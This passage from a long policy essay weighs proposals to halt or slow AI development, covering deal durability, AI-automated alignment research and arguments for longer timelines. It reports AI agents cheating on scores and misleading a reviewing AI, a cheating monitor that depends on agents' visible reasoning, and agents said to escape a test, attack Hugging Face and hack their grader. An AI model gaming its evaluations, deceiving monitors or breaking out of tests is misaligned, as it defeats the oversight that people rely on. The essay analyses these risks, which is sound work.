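| 50 | about 1% |

Plan A needs a deal to last for about ten years, so on these figures it would fail more often than not, and a halt of several decades would be far less likely to last. At this rate a deal would last ten to twelve years on average, however long the governments intended it to last. If alignment needed another fifty years of work, a halt would typically provide about a fifth of that time. A deal would have even odds of lasting thirty years if the risk of it failing were about 2.3% a year, roughly a quarter of Lifland's estimate.

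The assumption of constant risk may be too pessimistic, though. The reply under Zvi's post put the chance that the deal would dissolve or become significantly degraded before 2040 at "more like 50%", while a constant risk gives 58–64% over ten years. If both estimates are right, the risk must fall to around 4–5% a year after the first five years. If it stayed there, a deal would have a 30–35% chance of lasting twenty years, about double the chance in the table. This is weak evidence that the risk would fall, because Lifland may not have written the reply and the two estimates may not use the same definition of failure. A fall is still plausible, since agreements build up inspectors, habits and people whose jobs depend on them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

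A badly impaired deal might still slow AI down. If we count only complete dissolution as failure, the yearly risk is about half as large, and a deal's chance of lasting twenty years rises to 36–42%. Governments could also negotiate a new deal after the old one collapsed.

Still, a fifty-year halt would be likely to last only if the risk were much lower. This is no reason to think that alignment is easier than the institute believes, and if alignment does take generations, Plan A probably fails as well unless AI labour shortens the work enormously. But the estimate suggests that people who want a long halt should plan for it to end early. They need to explain either how they would keep the deal in force for much longer than Lifland expects or what they would have achieved by the time it ended.

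### Scaling during the deal or stopping

Lifland's preference for Plan A follows from the same estimate. If the deal collapsed after three years, people under Plan A would have spent those years using better AI for alignment research and to improve their own forecasts and decisions. Under Plan S they would have gained time but got much less useful work out of AI. He concludes that for any given amount of time, it is better to make AI more capable as long as developers are highly confident that doing so is safe.

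But a collapse under Plan A would also leave the world closer to superintelligence, because governments would have more capable AI systems and many more chips, which critics call "dry tinder", when the race resumed. Plan A therefore reduces both the time needed (N) and the time available after a collapse (A). Whether researchers end up better off depends on which it reduces more, so the amount of research they finished in three years isn't enough to settle the question. To address this, the group would give the parties the means to destroy one another's computing power, so that a country that broke the deal could not simply race ahead. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, pointed out that this would let any one of a few governments cause a worldwide shortage of computing power. He preferred that arrangement to one in which governments could cut off only the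 people they disliked.

It is also unclear which plan would produce the more stable deal. Lifland guesses that Plan S would be more likely to collapse, because better AI might help develop technology that keeps a deal stable. He isn't confident, since AI progress could also be destabilising. A commenter who preferred Plan S thought that letting AI approach dangerous levels might weaken the deal, because it would pass a natural stopping point that everybody could recognise. In the discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, somebody defended Plan A by saying that a deal against all AI progress couldn't last for millennia. That is true, but it is a weak objection to Plan S because hardly anybody thinks a halt needs to last that long. Lifland's guess is a better objection because it applies to a halt of twenty years.

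Lifland concedes that Plan S would be simpler at first and harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, governments are more likely to misjudge how safe a system is, allow companies to move too fast and cause a catastrophe. So the choice is largely between the risk that the deal ends too soon and the risk that somebody makes a fatal mistake while it is in force.

Suppose that Plan S needs *k* more years than Plan A, that either plan succeeds if the deal lasts long enough, and that a failed deal means disaster. If *s* is the chance that the deal survives five years, Plan A is better unless its scaling has more than a 1 − *s*^(*k*/5) chance of causing a catastrophe. With Lifland's figures, this threshold is 35–40% if Plan S needs five more years and 58–64% if it needs ten. But if the yearly risk to the deal were only 1%, the threshold for ten more years would be about 10%, and many people who worry about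 AI would put the danger of Plan A's scaling higher than that. The calculation leaves out the benefits of a partly completed halt, and it favours Plan S by assuming that its later scaling is perfectly safe.

Lifland says that if the deal were very unlikely to decline, he would consider the two plans close in value, with Plan S potentially better. He would still want developers to build superintelligence eventually, probably within 30–100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous. Even then he would differ from the institute, because he has a rough idea of when waiting itself becomes too risky.

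### Why some people prefer a shutdown

One commenter argued that Plan S is easier to achieve because its rule is easy to state: nobody trains new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Plan A requires regulators to decide repeatedly what is safe while companies keep developing AI. Nobody yet knows how to write regulations that reliably distinguish good safety arguments from bad ones, so the commenter thought Plan A made sense only if governance turned out surprisingly good. The commenter also wanted the world to start treating every new AI as a dangerous undertaking. That would probably take several years, but Plan A's initial pause lasts only about one.

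The commenter cites human cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power as precedents for Plan S, but neither is very close. Few governments or companies thought that cloning people would decide who dominated the world economy, and AI companies have far more money at stake. But the point about judgement is strong. If developers later resumed, Plan S would only have postponed the difficult decisions, though regulators might make better decisions after several years of preparation, as Lifland expects.

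The person who objected to Plan A in the discussion about legislation also said that it had more points of failure, and called handing power to AI in little more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent". The second objection would remain even if the alignment research succeeded, so it does not depend on any estimate of N or A.

Others doubt that the AI labour would be worth the risk. A commenter who thought Plan A significantly worse than Plan S said that alignment research, especially the exceptional work that brings a solution substantially closer, is not limited by the things current AIs do well or are on course to do well. The commenter also doubted that dozens of companies would consistently use the best safety techniques for years.

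Soares makes a similar argument in a statement that Zvi reproduces. He called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he expects that people working with AIs on alignment would converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen to it. If the institute is right that few people can recognise a real solution, billions of AI researchers might mainly produce more bad solutions that look convincing.

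Neither argument is conclusive. Plan A depends on the AI of the mid-2030s, and current systems are limited evidence of what that AI will be able to do. But the group can test it only after deciding to build it, and by then the group will already have taken on part of the risk. Soares thinks trying Plan A could be useful even if it failed. If the world were unusually competent and lucky, the work might produce warning signs that convinced leaders to switch to Plan S. He therefore said that trying Plan A didn't look "completely fatal".

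Another commenter doubted that governments could control millions of expert-level AIs for years. With so many brilliant minds at work, the commenter expected somebody to lose control within a few years, whatever the rules were. The authors replied, among other things, that regulators would see all legal research on AI. That would make secret progress less likely, but it doesn't fully answer the worry that the AIs themselves might get around their supervisors.

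Part of the disagreement is about what people would do with the extra time. One critic asked why the group's sketch of Plan S left out human intelligence enhancement, which the critic saw as the main reason for wanting more time. The sketch's author replied that a few gifted children would matter less than the critic thought, and might even race to superintelligence faster. Greatly raising everyone's intelligence would help much more, but the author thought this almost impossible within thirty years and very unlikely within sixty, even if a global ban held back AI for a century. If that is right, a halt meant to allow for such enhancement would have to last far longer than Lifland expects any deal to hold. The critic replied that people might be as far from understanding alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Someone who believes that has little reason to expect much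 from Plan A's ten years.

Some proposals fall in between. One commenter favoured a version of Plan A that would severely restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, and thought this could gain 15–30 years in many cases. The scenario instead lets computing power grow and tries to hold back algorithms. With fewer chips, there would be less computing power to race with if the deal collapsed. But someone replying to a similar proposal noted that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has powerful AI, and might gain a great deal in a world that had stopped developing AI.

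### If superintelligence is not close

Alexander admits that his argument depends on the forecast. He says the choice is between a superintelligence that has escaped control in 2033 and a slower world that cures cancer in 2035. Under Plan A, he expects yearly economic growth to reach double and even triple digits, so people would give up very little by slowing down. But this holds only if AI is about to become extremely powerful. If it is on course to produce only some impressive innovations in the 2040s, he writes, then he is "wrong about everything" and none of it matters.

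But it would matter to the people living under the deal. Governments would have put almost every advanced chip under inspection and limited what companies could develop, to prevent something that wasn't about to happen. Ramez Naam, a critic whose objections Zvi discusses, considers these controls a recipe for authoritarianism, though he accepts that the group doesn't intend that. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control and plausibly hostile AI.

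Zvi, who takes Plan A seriously but doesn't endorse it, agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. He thinks such a disruptive plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence was never going to arrive before 2050. He doesn't find it obvious that the danger is great enough for even a modest chance of superintelligence to justify the disruption, which would be real whether or not superintelligence is near. Buterin's position also depends on what he expects from AI, and he is uncertain. He would be close to Plan A's supporters if he were confident that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and would join its critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology.

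Lifland's estimate also makes the date matter, because a deal that begins too early may collapse before governments need it. If they signed one in 2030 but superintelligence would not have arrived until 2045 without it, a constant 8–10% annual risk of collapse would leave only a 22–27% chance that the deal was still working by then. The risk might be lower in a quiet period than in a crisis, and a deal signed at the last minute might fail at once because nobody had tested the inspections. But if agreements do tend to fail over time, a long timeline is a reason to prepare the inspections first and limit development later.

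The group says its dates are provisional and that it would recommend going slower or faster in the 2030s if its calculations changed. Zvi agreed with a critic that Plan A requires alignment to be hard enough to need a deal, yet easy enough to finish before the deal unravels. On the scenario's dates, alignment would have to take more than about four years from 2026 without a slowdown, but no more than about fourteen with a slowdown and help from expert-level AI.

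## The view that AI labour can finish alignment on a short schedule

Plan A relies on AI systems to do most of the alignment research, but only after a treaty has given them years to do it. Some AI companies hope to use the same kind of labour without a treaty. On this view, superintelligence may be only a few years away, but researchers could still finish alignment in time because AI labour would reduce N enough.

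Evidence that superintelligence is close doesn't refute this view, since the people who hold it already expect that. Evidence that alignment is hard doesn't refute it either, unless the hard parts are ones that AI systems can't do or can't speed up.

### From Superalignment to automated researchers

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team meant to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it on the problem of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to products.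 The team had used less than a quarter of its four years, so its end is little evidence about whether the plan could work. It is better evidence that a company under commercial pressure may abandon such a plan before finding out.

Leike moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and co-authored *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They gave AI agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Wen and colleagues also wrote that they had far more exciting research directions than people to work on them, a shortage that AI labour would relieve. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether AI could speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up work on its own successors.

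In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher that would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. In 2023 the company had hoped that such a system would help it solve the core problems of alignment by mid-2027, about eight months before it now expects to have the system.

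OpenAI's plan would shorten A as well as N. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents contributed less than people did. An agent's workday isn't necessarily worth a person's, and the agents rarely do high-level planning. OpenAI thinks that a shortage of computing power could hold back progress, as could hard-to-automate tasks that take up more and more of its researchers' time. It also says it doesn't know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

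### How much work fits into a year

Suppose alignment needs ten years of work at the pace of human researchers, and AI multiplies their output tenfold during a one-year takeoff. If every part of the work speeds up equally, researchers finish just in time.

If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, perhaps because some experiments take a fixed time to run or people have to decide whether a result is right, that tenth still takes a full year. The other nine years' worth of work takes 0.9 years, so the total is 1.9 years, and the researchers are little more than halfway through when takeoff ends. In general, if *f* is the share of the work that can't speed up and *m* is the multiplier for the rest, the time needed is N × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*m*). This formula, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, assumes that the slow part can't overlap with the rest. If the two could overlap completely,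 the work in this example would take one year.

The table shows how long ten years of human work would take.

| Share that can't speed up | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 50 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 years | 0.2 years | 0 years |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |
| 30% | 3.7 years | 3.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 5.0 years |

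Extra AI labour hardly helps beyond a certain point. Plan A, with its tens of billions of researcher-years, falls roughly in the last column, where only the share of the work that can't be sped up matters. If alignment needs sixty years of human work and a tenth of it can't be sped up, that tenth still takes six years however many AIs are working.

By this arithmetic, the slowdown ending of AI 2027, in which a company does many years of alignment work in four months, leaves little room for work that AI can't speed up. If "many years" means ten, and AI makes most of the work fifty times faster (the highest speedup in the scenario's account of 2027), then at most about 1.4% of the work could stay at its original speed. Nobody knows the real share, but 1.4% of ten years is under two months, which would have to cover all the waiting for experiments and human checking that couldn't overlap with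 anything else.

### A test on ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is the most detailed evidence about what AI labour can do for alignment. The study covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Anthropic's research blog carries the study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the narrower title describes the result better.

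For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open-weight model for about half an hour on a single chip, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It then tried another method, building on what the other agents had found. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model. An evaluator rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

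The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's behaviour and perfect behaviour a method closes. For example, a method that raises good behaviour from 60% to 90% of the time closes three-quarters of the gap. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that no agent had optimised for, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

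Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising methods. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat it. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's general abilities.

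The comparison favours the agents. The humans couldn't test an idea and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with 20% for the humans, but that 20% is the average of six proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, so the best human closed something like two-thirds of the gap without a trial run. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find, and they don't treat the result as a direct contest. An agent costs about $4 an hour, and Anthropic paid the humans $150.

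Even with those caveats, the result supports the view that AI labour can shorten N. Searching for training methods is a real part of alignment research, and the agents did it cheaply and quickly. They also didn't seem to need much direction, since they did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own idea as in 30 runs that started from a human one.

Another experiment comes closer to the companies' plan, in which each AI system helps align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on this data, only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after the full training. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same automated audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.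 Nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly less capable than the model it helped align, scoring 156 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, where the early Opus 4.8 scored 158.

### Work that nobody can score

Researchers can tell whether a method has worked on each of the ten failures, but they couldn't do so when aligning a superintelligence. They couldn't tell from its good scores, like those on the honesty tests in AI 2027, whether it had the right goals. The models in the study also posed no threat, so a wrong answer did no harm.

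Chen and colleagues write that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so an agent has nothing to optimise. People chose the failures and the measurements in this study, so if deciding what to measure is the slow part of alignment research, the agents sped up only the work that was already fast.

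*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the worry about unsupervised research. It focuses mostly on the possibility that, even without sabotage by AIs, the research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor AI reviewers notice. If the AIs simply failed to solve the problem, people would at least know. Bowkis and colleagues expect undetected errors because many important tasks in alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise.

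If they are right, the tenfold multiplier overstates the gain, because a mistaken solution that everyone believes doesn't count as finishing. People could check all of the AIs' output, but then checking becomes the slow share in the table, and it may grow as the output grows. If people check less of it, or leave the checking to other AIs, errors get through. Chen and colleagues cite this argument and avoid the problem by working only on tasks that can be scored by a benchmark. That's a sensible place to start, but it leaves out the tasks the argument is about.

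The agents' record on cheating is mildly encouraging. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten had written training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods reported in the study came from this cheating. However, the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor relied on agents revealing it in their written reasoning. Anthropic cautions that future models may not do so.

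### Too weak to help or too strong to trust

In the institute's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues respond to the objection that a short pause might be enough if AI systems can do the research. They concede that this plan might work if the companies had a detailed version of it and were far more cautious than the field is today. But the companies hadn't published a detailed version, and Scher and colleagues call relying on the plan an irresponsible gamble.

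They give two reasons. First, aligning a superintelligence looks difficult, so early AGI systems may not be able to do it quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them increases the danger that the research is meant to remove. Second, the early systems may be neither aligned nor controllable enough for their makers to get useful work out of them despite the misalignment.

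How serious the first reason is depends on whether AI systems can do the hard research before they can defeat their makers. If they can, and developers can hold them at that stage for a while, the plan has a chance. Plan A is largely a proposal for holding them there. Without a treaty, a company that reached that stage would have to stop improving its systems while its rivals went on, and it might have only months. So the institute's objection is strongest against a company in a race.

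The second reason is weaker than it looks. Scher and colleagues find it unlikely that early systems will be aligned, and unlikely that people could get useful work from misaligned ones, but the plan needs only one of these to happen. If there were a 30% chance that early systems were aligned, and a 30% chance of controlling them if they weren't, the chance of one or the other would be 51%. Their stronger point is that it would be hard to be justifiably confident of either, because a developer who can't tell whether the systems are helping has no good basis for going further.

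Research at Anthropic suggests that the developers' answer to both reasons is to go in small steps. Today's model has to align the next, only slightly more capable model rather than a superintelligence, and that model can then help to align the one after it. The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 is an early trial of such a step. The weakness is that errors can build up over many steps. If each step had a 95% chance of passing on the right goals, and nobody noticed when one went wrong, ten in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time. The odds would be much better if researchers usually noticed failures and could repeat the step, so again the plan depends on checking.

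The treaty would also remove most of the AI labour. Scher and colleagues want development to stop before any system can automate AI research. People would then do the alignment work with help from roughly present-day AI, and N would be close to the figure for human researchers alone. That is one reason the institute wants a halt that could last for decades, while others think a few years might be enough.

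### An extra year or two

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, holds a version of the view that AI can be made safe on a short schedule, but in September 2026 he said the schedule had become too short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test, attacked the AI company Hugging Face unprompted, and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

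He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it for alignment. He would spend the time on more careful operations, alignment, longer testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman agreed that the companies needed to slow down.

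Amodei saw no point in slowing down in 2023. Models then couldn't significantly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He therefore values a year of delay more when the available models resemble the dangerous ones. This is the opposite of the institute's reason for stopping early, and it implies that the best time for a slowdown depends on when such models arrive.

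A simple calculation shows why a year or two might matter so much to someone who expects AI to do most of the work. Suppose that building superintelligence and aligning it each need ten more years of human work, and that AI makes most of both jobs ten times faster but can't speed up a tenth of the alignment work or a twentieth of the capability work. Superintelligence then takes 1.45 years and alignment takes 1.9. The two would have finished together without AI labour, but now alignment is about five months late, and a one-year slowdown in building superintelligence would more than make up the difference. Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect such a gap. Capability research gets feedback easily, while the worst alignment failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, which makes each experiment take longer.

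If alignment needs sixty years of human work instead of ten, it takes 11.4 years with the same help, and a slowdown of a year or two would be almost useless. The slowdown would also matter less if superintelligence were thirty years away. Amodei's proposal therefore depends on the date more than the institute's does. His proposal makes most sense if N and A are both short and nearly equal. He estimates neither, and claims only that the extra time would greatly reduce the risk, not that it would be enough to finish alignment.

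At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He asked for a law that would make companies wait 60–90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic began with a voluntary 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that alignment and safety work are exempt, and that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. If the company draws that line honestly, the exemption is useful, because it lets alignment researchers use the newest AI labour a little before capability researchers can.

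The measures are small relative to the goal, though. Lifland, a co-author of Plan A, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians from his group's model, with wide uncertainty, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. But on his figures, the proposed wait would provide less than half of one extra year.

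Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, not one or two, even allowing for what he calls the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international deal. He and Amodei both expect dangerous AI soon, and both want AI systems to help with the research. They disagree about how much of the work will be left once AI has done its part, so agreeing on a date wouldn't settle their dispute.

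## The view that longer timelines make a halt unnecessary or premature

Some opponents of a halt, unlike Amodei, expect AI to change the world over decades. If they are right, people will have time to finish alignment research and to adapt laws and institutions as problems appear. A halt would then be unnecessary, and it might delay useful technology.

### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but gave people time to adjust. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

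Narayanan and Kapoor explained their reasoning more fully that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Developers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and legislatures adapt their structures and rules. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model does little to speed up most of them. Air traffic controllers still work with technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. So Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI's capabilities advance rapidly, and they don't think one disappointing model or one breakthrough should change anybody's mind. When people from the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said pretty much like 2025.

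On this view, benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so governments can respond at that stage and worry less about how fast companies develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to react quickly to harms nobody could foresee. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, says they also hold that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

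Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow effects on jobs and growth, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep control, because a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't need hospitals or banks to adopt it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, not while working for a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and someone can consistently accept one without the other.

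The case against a halt therefore rests mostly on their safety argument. They think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't look particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. They also consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. If that is right, nobody will ever have to align a superintelligence, and N hardly matters. Plan A relies on control too, but only for AI at about the level of human experts, and it accepts that control would fail against a superintelligence. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can go far beyond that level.

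Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real-world tasks leave room for AI to beat people as thoroughly as it does at chess. Elections, for example, might be so unpredictable that trained teams with simple software already forecast them about as well as anyone could. Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes more from tools than from biology, and that AI is one of those tools. But this reply works only while people understand and direct what the AI does. If a team passes on AI forecasts that it can't check, the forecasting ability is the AI's and not the team's.

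### Narayanan on self-improving AI

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because they thought the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI's own design. Narayanan was more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers. He defended their framework "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and said people should take that possibility seriously. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

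That September Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI research it delegates to Claude, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan disagreed, citing software development. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. He expects the same in research, where people will hand over every task they can specify and keep the work between tasks that is hard to put into words. AI can't speed up that remaining work, so it would limit how much faster research could go.

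He added that science as a whole has slowed by most measures while individual scientists have become more productive, and that AI may worsen the slowdown by leading everyone to similar ideas. His own team had found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but his argument is stronger because he didn't rely on this weakness, which developers might soon overcome. It does depend on AI research resembling software engineering, though, and a model's performance is much easier to measure than whether software has improved anyone's life.

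Narayanan wants to keep the human bottleneck because it keeps people in control. He considers closed-loop research, in which AI builds its successors with no people involved, a better target for regulation than computing power. He and the institute both fear fully automated AI research, but the institute would stop development well before anyone could attempt it. His rule would allow ordinary progress to continue for years. It would also be hard to enforce if companies removed people a little at a time, since no single step would look like closing the loop.

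### AGI soon, everything else later

Ajeya Cotra, who once wrote a well-known forecast of when AGI would arrive, writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that a decade ago people who worried about extinction argued with people who thought AGI might be a century off. Now even relative sceptics often expect it within five or ten years, or think it has already arrived. Cotra believes the dispute is "secretly still mostly about timelines", because these sceptics expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world.

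Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, seems to fit the description. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he said that something like AGI may already exist, and he put the risk of AI wiping out humanity on a par with aliens landing tomorrow. But his reason was that science fiction had made up the danger. Cotra's diagnosis doesn't cover everybody, since some people don't believe that AI would turn against its makers.

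Cotra asks people to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. (She uses "takeoff" more broadly than usual, for this whole transformation.) There are roughly three answers:

- **Fast takeoff:** AI improves itself through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months. It then develops technologies in days, weeks or months that would have taken people centuries.
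- **Slow takeoff:** AI must also automate the factories and machines that its own development depends on, so the world becomes unrecognisable over several years.
- **No takeoff:** research goes modestly faster, or AI merely prevents it from slowing down.

Someone who expects a fast takeoff has a strong reason to want a slowdown. Cotra would welcome a year or two to absorb 2100-level technology before 2200-level technology arrives. To someone who expects no takeoff, a slowdown would mean giving up useful technology to prevent something that wasn't going to happen.

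The length of the takeoff could matter more than the date of AGI. Suppose that alignment needs eight years of work from 2026, and that researchers can do half of it on today's models but need expert-level AI for the other half. If AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence six years later, they finish just in time. If AGI arrives in 2045 and superintelligence six months later, they finish the first half fifteen years early but have only six months for the remaining four years of work, so AI labour would have to speed it up eightfold. In the second case a halt in 2026 would be premature, but without that speedup governments would need to be able to stop development for about three and a half years from 2045.

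*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI that helps to improve AI, finds that growth would approach infinity at a particular date only if the time between generations of AI shrank rapidly towards zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential without this, so the result should do little to reassure a supporter of a halt. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating AI research wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence.

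Evidence from the economy can't settle the matter yet, because both Narayanan and a believer in fast takeoff would expect AI to spread slowly through offices and factories in 2026. On the fast view, physical technology hardly improves while AI is improving itself, and then it changes almost at once. It would be more informative to see whether AI progress accelerates as AI does more of the research.

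Some who reject the normal-technology view also oppose slowing down. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI normal. It concludes that America and its allies must not slow their defences while their adversaries accelerate. This objection to a halt does not depend on whether superintelligence is five or fifty years away.

### The price of waiting

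Other opponents of a halt argue that it would lead to deaths. One utilitarian writer thinks that people who want to delay AI usually treat human extinction like an asteroid strike that ends all civilisation, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own, and an impartial utilitarian would have to count its welfare too. The writer agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people who died, but delay would also mean that people alive now die before AI can cure diseases or slow ageing. On this argument, delay is rational for someone who puts the risk of extinction above about 50%, while someone who puts it below about 15% should want AI sooner.

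Critics replied that nobody has shown an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one, and that it is reasonable to care whether humanity survives. Supporters of a halt don't need to win that argument, because the institute's leaders put the risk above 90%, so they should want a delay even by the writer's own thresholds.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI, gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive (a person-affecting view) and leaves future generations for another paper.

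His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

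The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, and if they gained two, it would be under 5%. So the argument from lost lives is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is normal technology. A few years of delay would do little harm if AI's benefits spread slowly, and a technology that could abolish ageing soon after its arrival would hardly be normal.

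### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom then considers a delay that makes AI safer, assuming that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year while about one in forty people still die annually. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research prevents more expected deaths than the delay causes. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except the one for a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year. The paper's table gives 14.3 years for that case, the same as for an 80% starting risk, but its assumptions imply about 31 years. The last column also follows from those assumptions.

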